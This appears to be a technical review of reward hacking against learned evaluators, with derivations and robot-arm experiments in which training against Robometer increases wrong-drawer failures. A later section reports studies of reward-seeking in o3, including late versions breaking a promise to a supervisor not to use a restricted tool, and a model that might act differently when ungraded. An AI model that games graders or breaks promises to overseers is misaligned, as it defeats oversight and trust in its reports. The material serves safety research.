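The evaluator's mean squared error is only 0.004, and it scores a random success above a random failure 99.8% of the time. But a policy that maximises the score hides the drawer every time and never opens it, so its regret is 1, the largest possible. If the arm hid the drawer ten times less often, the measured error would fall to 0.0004 and the regret would still be 1. A test on 100 random attempts would miss the problem about 90% of the time.

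*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler example of the same kind, in which an evaluator overrates a few answers that a language model rarely writes.

A low enough error rules the problem out. The true rewards for opening and hiding the drawer differ by 1, so the evaluator can score hiding above opening only if its errors close that gap. With the shares in the table, that takes a mean squared error of at least about 0.001, so any evaluator with a lower error is safe to maximise. If hiding were ten times rarer, the safe level would be ten times lower. No single error level is therefore safe for every dataset, and an engineer can't work out the right one without knowing how rare the worst mistake is.

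### The best policy under a penalty

Many training methods also penalise the policy for departing from its initial behaviour, as RIFT does. If r(τ) is the evaluator's total reward for a trajectory τ, such a method maximises:

E_π[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the initial policy and β is the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the new policy's trajectories. To find the best policy, define:

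π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(τ) = β log(π\*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into:

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Training therefore multiplies each trajectory's initial probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and says researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

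1/β measures the strength of optimisation. (Some papers, including Dandapanthula and colleagues', write this strength as β.) When 1/β is zero, the policy does not change. As 1/β grows without limit, the policy approaches pure reward maximisation, but only among trajectories the initial policy could produce, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out.

The formula assumes that training finds the optimum and can adjust each trajectory's probability separately. A language model can come fairly close to meeting these assumptions because it generates every token. A robot can't control how smoothly a drawer slides, and fine-tuning can produce movements that its initial policy almost never made. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a first approximation when training changes the whole policy network.

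### Weak optimisation

The same reweighting applies to groups of trajectories. If an outcome c, such as success, starts with a share p₀(c) of the attempts, its new share is:

p(c) = p₀(c) × (average of exp(r/β) within c) / (average of exp(r/β) over all attempts)

When 1/β is small, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The outcome's share is then multiplied by about:

1 + (mean reward within c − mean reward over all attempts) / β

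Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if and only if its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if other outcomes have higher mean rewards.

The table applies the full formula to the drawer task, with 1/β = 2. The starting shares and rewards are averages from one experiment by Luo and colleagues, and all attempts with the same outcome get the same reward.

| Outcome | Starting share | Reward r | exp(2r) | Share × exp(2r) | New share |
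|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.61 | 29% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 48% |

The overall mean reward is 0.32. Successes and wrong-object failures both score well above it, so both become more common in place of other failures. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would see it rise from 17% to 29% and might conclude that the evaluator was working, even though the arm would also be pulling the upper drawer about 60% more often.

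Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. They also give an exact formula for the change in how often a behaviour occurs, at any strength of optimisation:

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The behaviour's initial frequency is p, and the average of exp(r/β) is m₁ over attempts that show the behaviour and m₀ over those that don't. The change in the behaviour's frequency contains the factor p(1 − p), which is small when the initial policy almost always or almost never shows the behaviour, so weak optimisation changes such behaviour very little.

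The comparison with the overall mean works for the drawer because a wrong-object failure can replace any other kind of attempt. Luo and colleagues also studied a stacking task in which the initial policy picks one of two cubes by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mostly replaces stacking the right one. Wrong stacks then become more common relative to right ones only if their mean reward is higher, however low the rewards for other failures are.

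### Strong optimisation

As 1/β rises, exp(r/β) magnifies small differences in reward. With the constant rewards above, wrong-object failures peak at about 37% of attempts when 1/β is around 9. Their share then declines because successes score 0.03 higher.

Real scores vary within each outcome, and strong optimisation depends on the highest of them. Suppose 5% of the wrong-object failures, or 0.7% of all attempts, score 0.95, and the rest score 0.59. Their mean is still 0.61. The table compares the two cases:

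| 1/β | Success, constant scores | Wrong object, constant scores | Success, a few very high scores | Wrong object, a few very high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | 29% | 23% | 29% | 23% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% | 41% | 57% |
| 20 | 69% | 31% | 5% | 95% |

At 1/β = 2, the two cases are almost identical. At 1/β = 20, the few very high scores dominate, and the arm opens the right drawer less often than it did before training. This is the more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while true performance falls. Luo and colleagues found signs that Robometer is vulnerable to it. Among 20,992 attempts on a second drawer layout, 13 of the 16 with the highest scores were wrong-object failures.

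Shapira and colleagues point out that a behaviour with a below-average mean reward becomes less common under weak optimisation, but can become more common under strong optimisation if it includes a few of the highest-scoring attempts.

Researchers have found a similar effect when a model produces several answers without further training and the evaluator picks the highest-scoring one. If 0.7% of answers are failures that score 0.95, and no other answer scores as high, the evaluator will pick a failure about 3% of the time when choosing from 4 answers and about half the time when choosing from 100.

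*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the turning point using the same many-dimensional shape of possible policies that Pronovost and colleagues used. Each reward function corresponds to a direction through the shape. If the evaluator's direction is close to the true one, moving along it raises both rewards at first. Once the policy reaches one of the shape's flat faces, it can only increase the evaluator's reward further by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward.

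### What a penalty changes

A penalty can keep the policy from being optimised so far that a rare error dominates its behaviour. In the example where the gripper sometimes hides the drawer, moderate optimisation helps. At 1/β = 3, the arm opens the drawer in 92% of attempts and hides it in 4%. At 1/β = 10, it opens the drawer in 2% and hides it in 98%. The two outcomes are equally common when 1/β is about 6.2.

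If the hidden drawer were ten times rarer to begin with, the measured error would fall by a factor of ten, but the crossing point would rise only to about 8.5. The engineer could optimise only about a third harder before the failure dominated, because the crossing point depends on the logarithm of the drawer's rarity.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a general limit on the harm:

regret ≤ (1/2β) × C × V

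Regret here includes the penalty, so it compares the trained policy with the best policy under the true reward and the same β. V is the variance of the evaluator's error on the labelled data. A constant error doesn't count, because it shifts every score equally. C, the coverage factor, is the largest factor by which any attempt can become more common than it was in the labelled data, across the policies that come from using the evaluator's reward, the true reward or any mixture of the two. The result assumes that training reaches the penalised optimum and that the labelled data could include anything the initial policy can produce.

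For the hidden drawer, V is about 0.004. At 1/β = 1, C is about 4, so the regret is at most 0.008. At 1/β = 10, C is about 980 and the bound is about 20, which guarantees nothing when the true reward lies between 0 and 1. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) likewise describes coverage as amplifying the reward model's error when the policy moves into regions that were rare in its training data. A better algorithm can't always avoid this amplification. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learning method, some true reward forces a regret of order √(Cε), where ε is the error of the best reward model available to that method.

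Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) nonetheless argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that existing methods do worse than they need to because the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is too weak. They recommend the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π/π₀ under the new policy, minus 1. If the new policy always hid the drawer, making that attempt 1,000 times as likely as under π₀, the Kullback–Leibler divergence would be log 1,000, or about 6.9, and the chi-squared divergence would be 999.

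Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence to guarantee a minimum improvement. Suppose the evaluator's rewards have a positive correlation ρ with the true rewards on the initial policy's behaviour, and the new policy does only things that the initial policy sometimes did. Then:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (score gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²))

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the initial policy. If the correlation is 0.8, the score gain is 1 and the divergence is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4 instead, the true reward could fall by 0.25.

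The divergence in this formula compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Penalties often compare only the action probabilities in each state, and Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no such penalty can provide a similar guarantee in general. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy chose actions close to the initial policy's but usually gave slightly less insulin. These small differences added up, and the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

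Penalties for diverging from the initial policy can also fail when scores have no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider evaluators with heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Suppose the initial policy gives a certain answer once in a hundred million attempts, and the evaluator scores that answer 10,000. A policy that gives it once in a thousand attempts raises its average score by 10, but its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial policy is only about 0.01. In the extreme case, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence while being no better than the initial policy.

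Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can instead raise true quality without limit. The language reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent. Robometer's errors on the drawer task aren't independent, since they are concentrated on one kind of failure. Robometer's success probability can't exceed 1, which rules out the catastrophic case but not the takeover in the strong-optimisation table.

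No choice of β corrects the scores. In the drawer example with constant rewards, a stronger penalty slows the growth of both wrong-object failures and successes.

### How a good overall score hides the fault

Researchers often summarise an evaluator's accuracy with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

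Luo and colleagues measured Robometer's AUROC on the attempts that supplied the starting shares in the example. It was 0.85, which looks reassuring. But this figure is an average over two kinds of failure:

AUROC = λ × A_wrong + (1 − λ) × A_other

λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures, here 72 out of 424, or 0.17. A_wrong compares successes only with wrong-object failures and was 0.54, barely better than guessing. A_other compares successes with other failures and was 0.91. The calculation is:

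0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76, because AUROC averages over all failures and most of them involved little progress and were easy to recognise.

The overall AUROC also changes when the policy changes. After the reweighting at 1/β = 2, wrong-object failures would make up about a third of all failures. Robometer's overall AUROC would then fall to about 0.79, even if it still separated each pair of outcomes as well as before.

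A perfect AUROC wouldn't rule out the problem either. With the constant rewards in the worked example, every success scores 0.64 and every failure scores less, so the AUROC is 1. Wrong-object failures still rise from 14% to 23%, because under weak optimisation an outcome's growth depends on how far its reward is above the mean, and AUROC measures only whether successes score higher than failures.

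### When errors do little harm

An evaluator's errors don't always damage the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In a simplified model with a single prompt and unrelated answers, the push towards an answer y is:

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

If an error leaves an answer's score below the initial average, the answer generally doesn't become more likely. Training also responds very slowly to errors on improbable answers. In the hidden-drawer example, training initially pushes the policy towards opening the drawer about 166 times as strongly as towards hiding it. A short training run might therefore stop before the failure becomes visible, even though a policy that maximised the score would always hide the drawer. The guarantee that such errors are harmless weakens quickly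 as training continues.

Some evaluator errors even help training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the rest have −1. If the mediocre answer starts out much more likely than the best one, training on the true reward can get stuck on it for a long time. An evaluator that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids this, and the policy finds the best answer sooner. The opposite error, giving a moderately high score to a common bad answer, can stall training even if the best answer scores higher.

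Ranking accuracy counts all of a reward model's ranking errors equally. Shang and colleagues designed a measure that ignores some errors likely to be harmless. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each, and used a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4.

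Training depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the initial policy's answers all get similar rewards, so a more accurate reward model can be worse for training. For example, an evaluator might rank every attempt correctly but give them all scores between 0.50 and 0.51. At 1/β = 2, training would increase the probability of the best attempt relative to the worst by only about 2%.

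## What have policies done when trained against learned evaluators?

The reweighting formula predicts that training a robot arm with Robometer will increase how often it opens the middle drawer and how often it pulls out the upper one. Luo and colleagues trained the arm and counted both outcomes.

### The drawer experiment

The starting policy was trained on demonstrations, without a learned reward. In 512 simulated test attempts, it opened the middle drawer 17.2% of the time. In another 14.1%, it failed by acting on the wrong object.

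In each training run, PPO adjusted the policy over 5,040 new attempts. Some runs used Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of the attempt as the only reward. The control runs used the simulator's completion signal, which is based on how far the middle drawer is open. The task, starting policy, algorithm and amount of training were the same in both groups, so a consistent difference between the groups must come from the reward.

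The table shows the average change in each outcome, in percentage points. It includes two more rewards that the researchers tested from the same starting policy.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's recipe, with early stopping | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

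With Robometer, the success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but wrong-object failures also rose, from 14% to 25%. By the end, the arm opened the wrong drawer almost as often as the right one. These failures increased by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five Robometer runs, and by no more than 4.1 points in any control run. The average increase was 9.2 points larger with Robometer than in the control runs, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result, and the difference over all eight runs per reward was 8.3 points.

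Some of the new successes were flawed too. Over the eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that increase came from attempts in which the arm also pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm. With the completion signal, about a quarter of the increase came from such attempts.

The policies trained with Robometer and those trained with the completion signal ended up about equally far from the starting policy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a larger change to the policy doesn't seem to explain the gap in wrong-object failures. The gap also stayed between about 8 and 11 points when the researchers changed the threshold for a wrong-object failure from 20 mm to values between 5 and 40 mm.

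A second experiment used a different drawer layout and started from a policy already trained against both RoboReward and Robometer. Further training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, while training with a version of the completion signal raised success by 13.3 points and left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged.

The researchers compared outcomes in the same 512 test situations before and after training. Across the five Robometer runs, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training therefore mostly converted ordinary failures into the two higher-scoring outcomes, as the formula predicts.

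Robometer seems to detect that a drawer is opening, largely regardless of which drawer the instruction names. The researchers rescored 3,584 stored attempts after changing only the instruction. With "open the middle drawer", the average score was 0.68 for attempts that opened the middle drawer and 0.62 for wrong-object failures. With "open the top drawer", the order should have reversed, but the averages were 0.75 and 0.60, respectively. With "pick up the cup", both fell below 0.02, so the instruction had some effect.

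### A second reward model and a real robot

RoboReward-8B gives a grade instead of a probability of success, but it made the same mistake of scoring wrong-object failures as highly as successes. Before training, its average score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, was 0.95 for both, compared with 0.79 for all attempts. Each of the three training runs that used it raised wrong-object failures by at least 10.7 points.

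Luo and colleagues then ran the simulator-trained policies on a physical arm, in front of a cabinet built to match the simulated one. They tested three policies trained with each reward, giving each policy 40 trials in a shuffled order. The starting policy had 120 trials. Success required opening the middle drawer by at least 6 cm.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
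| Trained with the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

On the real cabinet, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. They opened the wrong drawer in 9, 11 and 9 of their 40 trials each, compared with 3, 5 and 4 for the policies trained with the completion signal. The gap in wrong-object failures was 14.2 percentage points, but with this many trials the true gap could plausibly be between 4 and 25 points.

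None of these policies learned on the physical robot. The trials therefore show that the behaviour carries over from simulation, but they don't show what training on real video would have done. However, the incentive was also present in real video. In recordings of the starting policy's trials, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials.

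### Predicting which cube the robot would stack

The stacking task was a harder test of the formula because Luo and colleagues wrote down their predictions before training. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. Robometer's scores also depended on position. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, stacks made with the cube from the lower position scored higher, whether it was the target or the decoy.

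The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase wrong stacks if the decoy was always in the lower position, but not if they swapped the cubes. In a third arrangement, the target stayed in the upper position but the decoy was sometimes blue.

| Target's position | Decoy | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
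| Lower | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Upper | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on the simulator's record of correct stacks eliminated wrong stacks, which showed that the task was learnable and Robometer was the problem. In the other two, training with Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. An engineer who had tested only those two would probably have concluded that Robometer could distinguish the cubes.

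The third prediction depended on the scores and on which behaviours the policy could change independently. If the policy could have chosen a position separately for each decoy colour, the formula would have predicted more wrong stacks with the near-red decoy. But the policy largely chose the same position for both colours. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue decoy, which made the upper position, where the target was, the better choice overall. It may be hard to work out which behaviours a more flexible robot can change independently.

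The formula gave the right direction of change in nine studies, including the drawer experiments, and seven of those predictions were made before training. It predicted the size of the changes less well. For the drawer runs with Robometer, it gave a 7.2-point increase in wrong-object failures, while the measured increase over eight runs was 10.2 points. Even this calculation wasn't a full advance prediction, because it used the rise in reward that training had achieved.

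### Stronger optimisation

In the main drawer runs, success and wrong-object failures both rose. In a second version of the experiment, Luo and colleagues also produced the fall in success that the formula predicts under strong optimisation. Their policy generates each movement by gradually refining random noise. In this version, they froze the policy's network and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise sequences. The algorithm had far fewer behaviours to choose from, but it could quickly concentrate on the highest-scoring ones.

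In one run with GRPO, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 test attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. A policy trained the same way on the completion signal had 54 successes and one wrong-object failure. Robometer's average score was 0.79 for the policy that mostly opened the wrong drawer and 0.62 for the policy that mostly opened the right one.

Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 runs of this version, which covered both tasks and used either Robometer or LIV, an older model that compares a single image with the instruction. In the drawer task, they increased in all five runs with Robometer but in none of the six with LIV. In stacking, wrong stacks increased with LIV in all four runs with a blue decoy and in none with a near-red one, roughly the reverse of the pattern with Robometer.

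These results don't show how common the problem is in ordinary robot training. The experiments cover only two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward in the main version. Only the drawer task was run on a physical robot. Both tasks include an obvious decoy, and the upper drawer starts partly open, which may make it easier to pull. The main runs were short, and nearly half of the drawer attempts were still ordinary failures at the end, so longer training might have improved or worsened the balance of outcomes.

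### When the score also ends the attempt

Robometer's published recipe gives the agent a penalty of 1 minus the estimated progress at each step until the success test fires. On the drawer task, the test fired more often on wrong-object failures than on real successes, and about 59 steps earlier. If estimated progress is 0.6, the penalty is 0.4 per step, so stopping 59 steps earlier reduces the total penalty by about 24.

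Under the recipe, the starting policy's attempts had an average return of about −110. Successes averaged about −86 and wrong-object failures about −89, so opening the wrong drawer was rewarded nearly as well as opening the right one, and much better than a typical attempt.

Luo and colleagues trained three policies on this return. Wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points, about as much as when Robometer's final success estimate was the only reward, so neither the progress scores nor the early stop protected against this error. Success rose by 5.7 points, compared with 10.2 for the final estimate alone, but with so few runs this difference may be due to chance.

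It is less clear that the early stop made things worse. When the researchers used the reweighting formula to compare the two rewards at equal strength, it predicted slightly fewer wrong-object failures under the full recipe. Their training runs also tested only part of the effect of stopping. The simulated arm always continued for all 300 steps, and the code only calculated the reward as if the attempt had ended when the test fired. With a real stop, an arm that pulled the upper drawer first would also lose the chance to open the middle one.

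### Robot training that went better

Robometer reports much better results with the same method on a physical arm that had to take a bowl out of a dish rack. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues left a large pretrained policy unchanged and trained a smaller one to steer it by choosing its input noise. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes of robot time, the success rate was 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward.

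On the longer task with the corn and the pot, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its top grade when the corn landed beside the pot, and after training with it, the arm often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, but the arm's behaviour matches the error in RoboReward's grades.

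Robometer never falsely detected success while training the arm on the bowl task, but its success test counted most wrong-object failures at the cabinet as successes. This is probably because a bowl looks quite different from the other objects on a table, while the drawers differ mainly in position. Luo and colleagues note that vision-language models are known to have trouble with spatial references like "middle". Robometer's accuracy on the bowl task is therefore weak evidence that it can judge drawer tasks.

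RoboReward also reports success with a physical robot arm, which Lee and colleagues trained to move a toy monkey onto a towel and to pull out a drawer. In one set of runs, a person judged success. In the others, the reward was a grade from RoboReward-8B or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for reasoning about robots. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving the monkey | Pulling out the drawer |
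|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In simulation, a reward model's accuracy on stored attempts had a correlation of 0.83 with the success rate of policies trained with it. The paper concludes that testing accuracy in advance is an effective way to predict how well training will go.

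Luo and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this correlation, but they limit what an engineer can infer from it. The simulated reward models were mostly versions of one model saved at different stages of training, so some were much less accurate than others. The comparison shows that a poorly trained evaluator is worse than a well-trained one. It doesn't compare equally accurate evaluators that make different mistakes. It also counts only successes, so it wouldn't reveal whether one kind of failure became more common at the same time. The instruction on the real robot was to "pull the drawer out", which doesn't require the evaluator to tell one drawer from another.

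### Overoptimisation in language models

Research on language models has mostly looked for the point at which training harder against a reward model starts to make answers worse. The best-known experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring quality throughout training would have required far too many human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its labels and optimised language models against those. These reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

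They also found simple formulas for the gold score. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial policy. When the reward model picks the best of several answers, the change in the gold score is approximately:

d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gold score peaks at d = 5 with a gain of 2.5, and at d = 10 the gain is zero. For reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d) fitted best. Larger reward models generally allowed a higher gold score. These results measure agreement with the gold model, so they can't reveal errors that it shares with the reward models.

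Learned verifiers for mathematics can fail in the same way. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to estimate whether a written solution was correct and used it to choose among many solutions to the same problem. Accuracy improved as the number of candidates rose to about 400 and then declined, because a larger pool was more likely to include a wrong solution that fooled the verifier. The language model wasn't trained against the verifier, so this shows the effect of selection alone.

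More recently, researchers have questioned how reward models are tested. As Luo and colleagues note, two studies from 2025 found that accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons imperfectly predicts what happens after optimisation. Shang and colleagues' experiments with 13 reward models suggest the same.

Researchers have also begun to track particular behaviours, because measuring overall success alone can miss problems. Shapira and colleagues predicted which reward models would increase agreement with a user's false beliefs, and they got the direction of the change right when the reward model was used to pick the best of several answers. In Luo and colleagues' main drawer runs, success was still rising when the runs ended, so a search for the point where it starts to fall would have found nothing wrong.

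A noisy evaluator doesn't always lead to a decline within a normal training run. Yao and colleagues' coding agents, for example, were still improving when training ended.

### Exploiting an error or aiming for approval

The arm that pulls the upper drawer receives camera images and joint readings, but no information about Robometer. Training made certain movements more likely because Robometer had scored them highly. If an engineer replaced Robometer with a perfect evaluator, the arm would keep pulling the upper drawer until further training changed its behaviour.

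A language model can take in information about how people train and test it, so it could also learn a more general strategy of working out what output a grader (any automated process that scores the model's output) will score highly and producing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A coding model that hacks its reward by always skipping difficult tests may only be repeating a trick that earned reward in the past, without using any information about the grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well if it has learned that good behaviour earns reward.

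To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model had learned about its grader and measured whether its behaviour followed. They made two copies of the model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they stated the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. The measure is:

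grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them) − (rate when users prefer them)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points towards the grader's preference. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. Using two opposed preferences matters because a model that had read only about graders rewarding comprehensions might use them for other reasons. For example, the documents could have made comprehensions more familiar, or the model could have inferred that users like them too.

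Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but models can recognise this as a test. One model wrote that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. Reading a model's reasoning can also miss reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal it, two versions of OpenAI's o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%.

The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. This suggests the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

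Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. Højmark and colleagues give the results in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026):

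| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents that favoured finishing the task changed little. The documents that favoured honesty almost stopped the behaviour, even though they also stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty.

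The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. They trained three models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and each model's largest gap on short Python tasks favoured the intended party. A model that another group had deliberately trained to hack rewards had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second reward-hacking model, which had learned to hack less thoroughly, changed far less.

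The evidence that ordinary training increases reward-seeking comes from a single run, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The later versions may also have learned more from the documents about graders, which alone would widen the gap. For coding style, the small changes between other parties count against this explanation, but the honesty test had no such comparison.

The result also isn't specific to learned evaluators. The documents described graders for tasks with checkable answers, and such a grader can be an ordinary program. A model could learn to seek reward from a grader that never makes a mistake. During training it would look exactly like a model doing what its developers intended, and the difference might appear only when the model learned that nobody was grading it.

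## When can a learned evaluator be relied on, and what repairs it?

Engineers usually choose an evaluator by its accuracy on recorded attempts, but an evaluator accurate enough to sort videos can still be unsafe to train a robot with. Liang, Lin and colleagues built the RRM-Bench-1K benchmark to find out which uses today's evaluators are good enough for. It contains 1,117 videos of learned policies controlling real robots on 52 tasks, so its failures are ones that policies actually make. Annotators marked when the robot achieved or undid each part of a task, and whether each camera view showed enough to judge it.

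### What recorded attempts reveal

In most recordings, a robot that moves as if it is doing the task is also making progress, so an evaluator can get high marks by following the motion. The benchmark has four "contrast suites" of videos in which the usual clues are misleading:

- The robot makes the right motion without the effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- The robot moves an object skilfully, but it is the wrong object or ends up in the wrong place.
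- The robot achieves something and then undoes it.
- The camera doesn't show the part of the scene that decides whether the attempt succeeded.

The researchers tested 27 evaluators, including Robometer, RoboReward and general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The best ranked whole attempts fairly well. With GPT-6.1 Sol and two others, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. Keeping only the tenth of attempts that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest would roughly double the share of full successes compared with a random sample.

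Scores given during an attempt were much less reliable. The researchers checked, second by second, whether the score rose when the robot made progress and fell when it lost progress. The smaller version of RoboReward detected only 4% of the losses. Robometer detected 26%, but most of the losses it reported were false alarms. About nine in ten changes were gains. A rule that always predicted a gain outperformed half of the specialised single-camera evaluators, even on a measure that weights gains and losses equally.

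In one video, a robot knocks over the shelf while putting books back. Its true progress drops to zero, but two of the nine evaluators plotted for this video gave a higher score at the end than before the shelf fell. Evaluators had even more trouble with wrong placements. Unlike a dropped object, which looks like a setback, an object in the wrong place looks like progress unless the evaluator checks its location against the instruction.

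A popular test doesn't reveal this weakness because it measures how closely an evaluator's score follows elapsed time in successful videos. A score that simply tracked time would get a perfect 1.0. The smaller RoboReward got 0.81 even though it missed nearly every fall.

None of the evaluators could indicate that the decisive view was missing, even though more than a third of the single views gave only partial or insufficient evidence. When a view showed nothing of the task, most evaluators that compared pairs of images still output progress. Five evaluators with a separate input for each camera did better with one poor view and two others than with one good view alone.

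Good results on the benchmark don't guarantee good results on a new task. In the first two suites, Robometer scored few failures as highly as a typical full success, but on Luo and colleagues' cabinet task, it scored wrong-object failures almost as highly as successes.

### How much accuracy does a decision need?

Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that the accuracy an evaluator needs grows with the optimisation pressure on it. Filtering requires only a roughly correct ranking of whole attempts. Monitoring requires the evaluator to detect failures as they happen. A step-by-step reward needs the most accuracy, because training pushes the policy towards attempts in which the score and the true outcome differ. The benchmark involved no policy training, so it supports this argument only indirectly.

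Keeping only the best-scoring tenth of a set of attempts can make any kind of failure at most ten times as common, so a failure that starts at 1% of attempts can reach at most 10% of those kept. If a policy learns to reproduce the kept attempts, and the engineer filters its new attempts the same way, the failure could reach 100% in the second round. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times.

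The survey recommends using an evaluator first to choose between candidate actions, then to reject known bad behaviour, then for small controlled updates, and only at the end for full policy training.

### Checking the starting policy's failures

Luo and colleagues turned the reweighting formula into a check that engineers can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy on a set of test situations.
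2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the evaluator.
4. Flag the evaluator if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they could replace.

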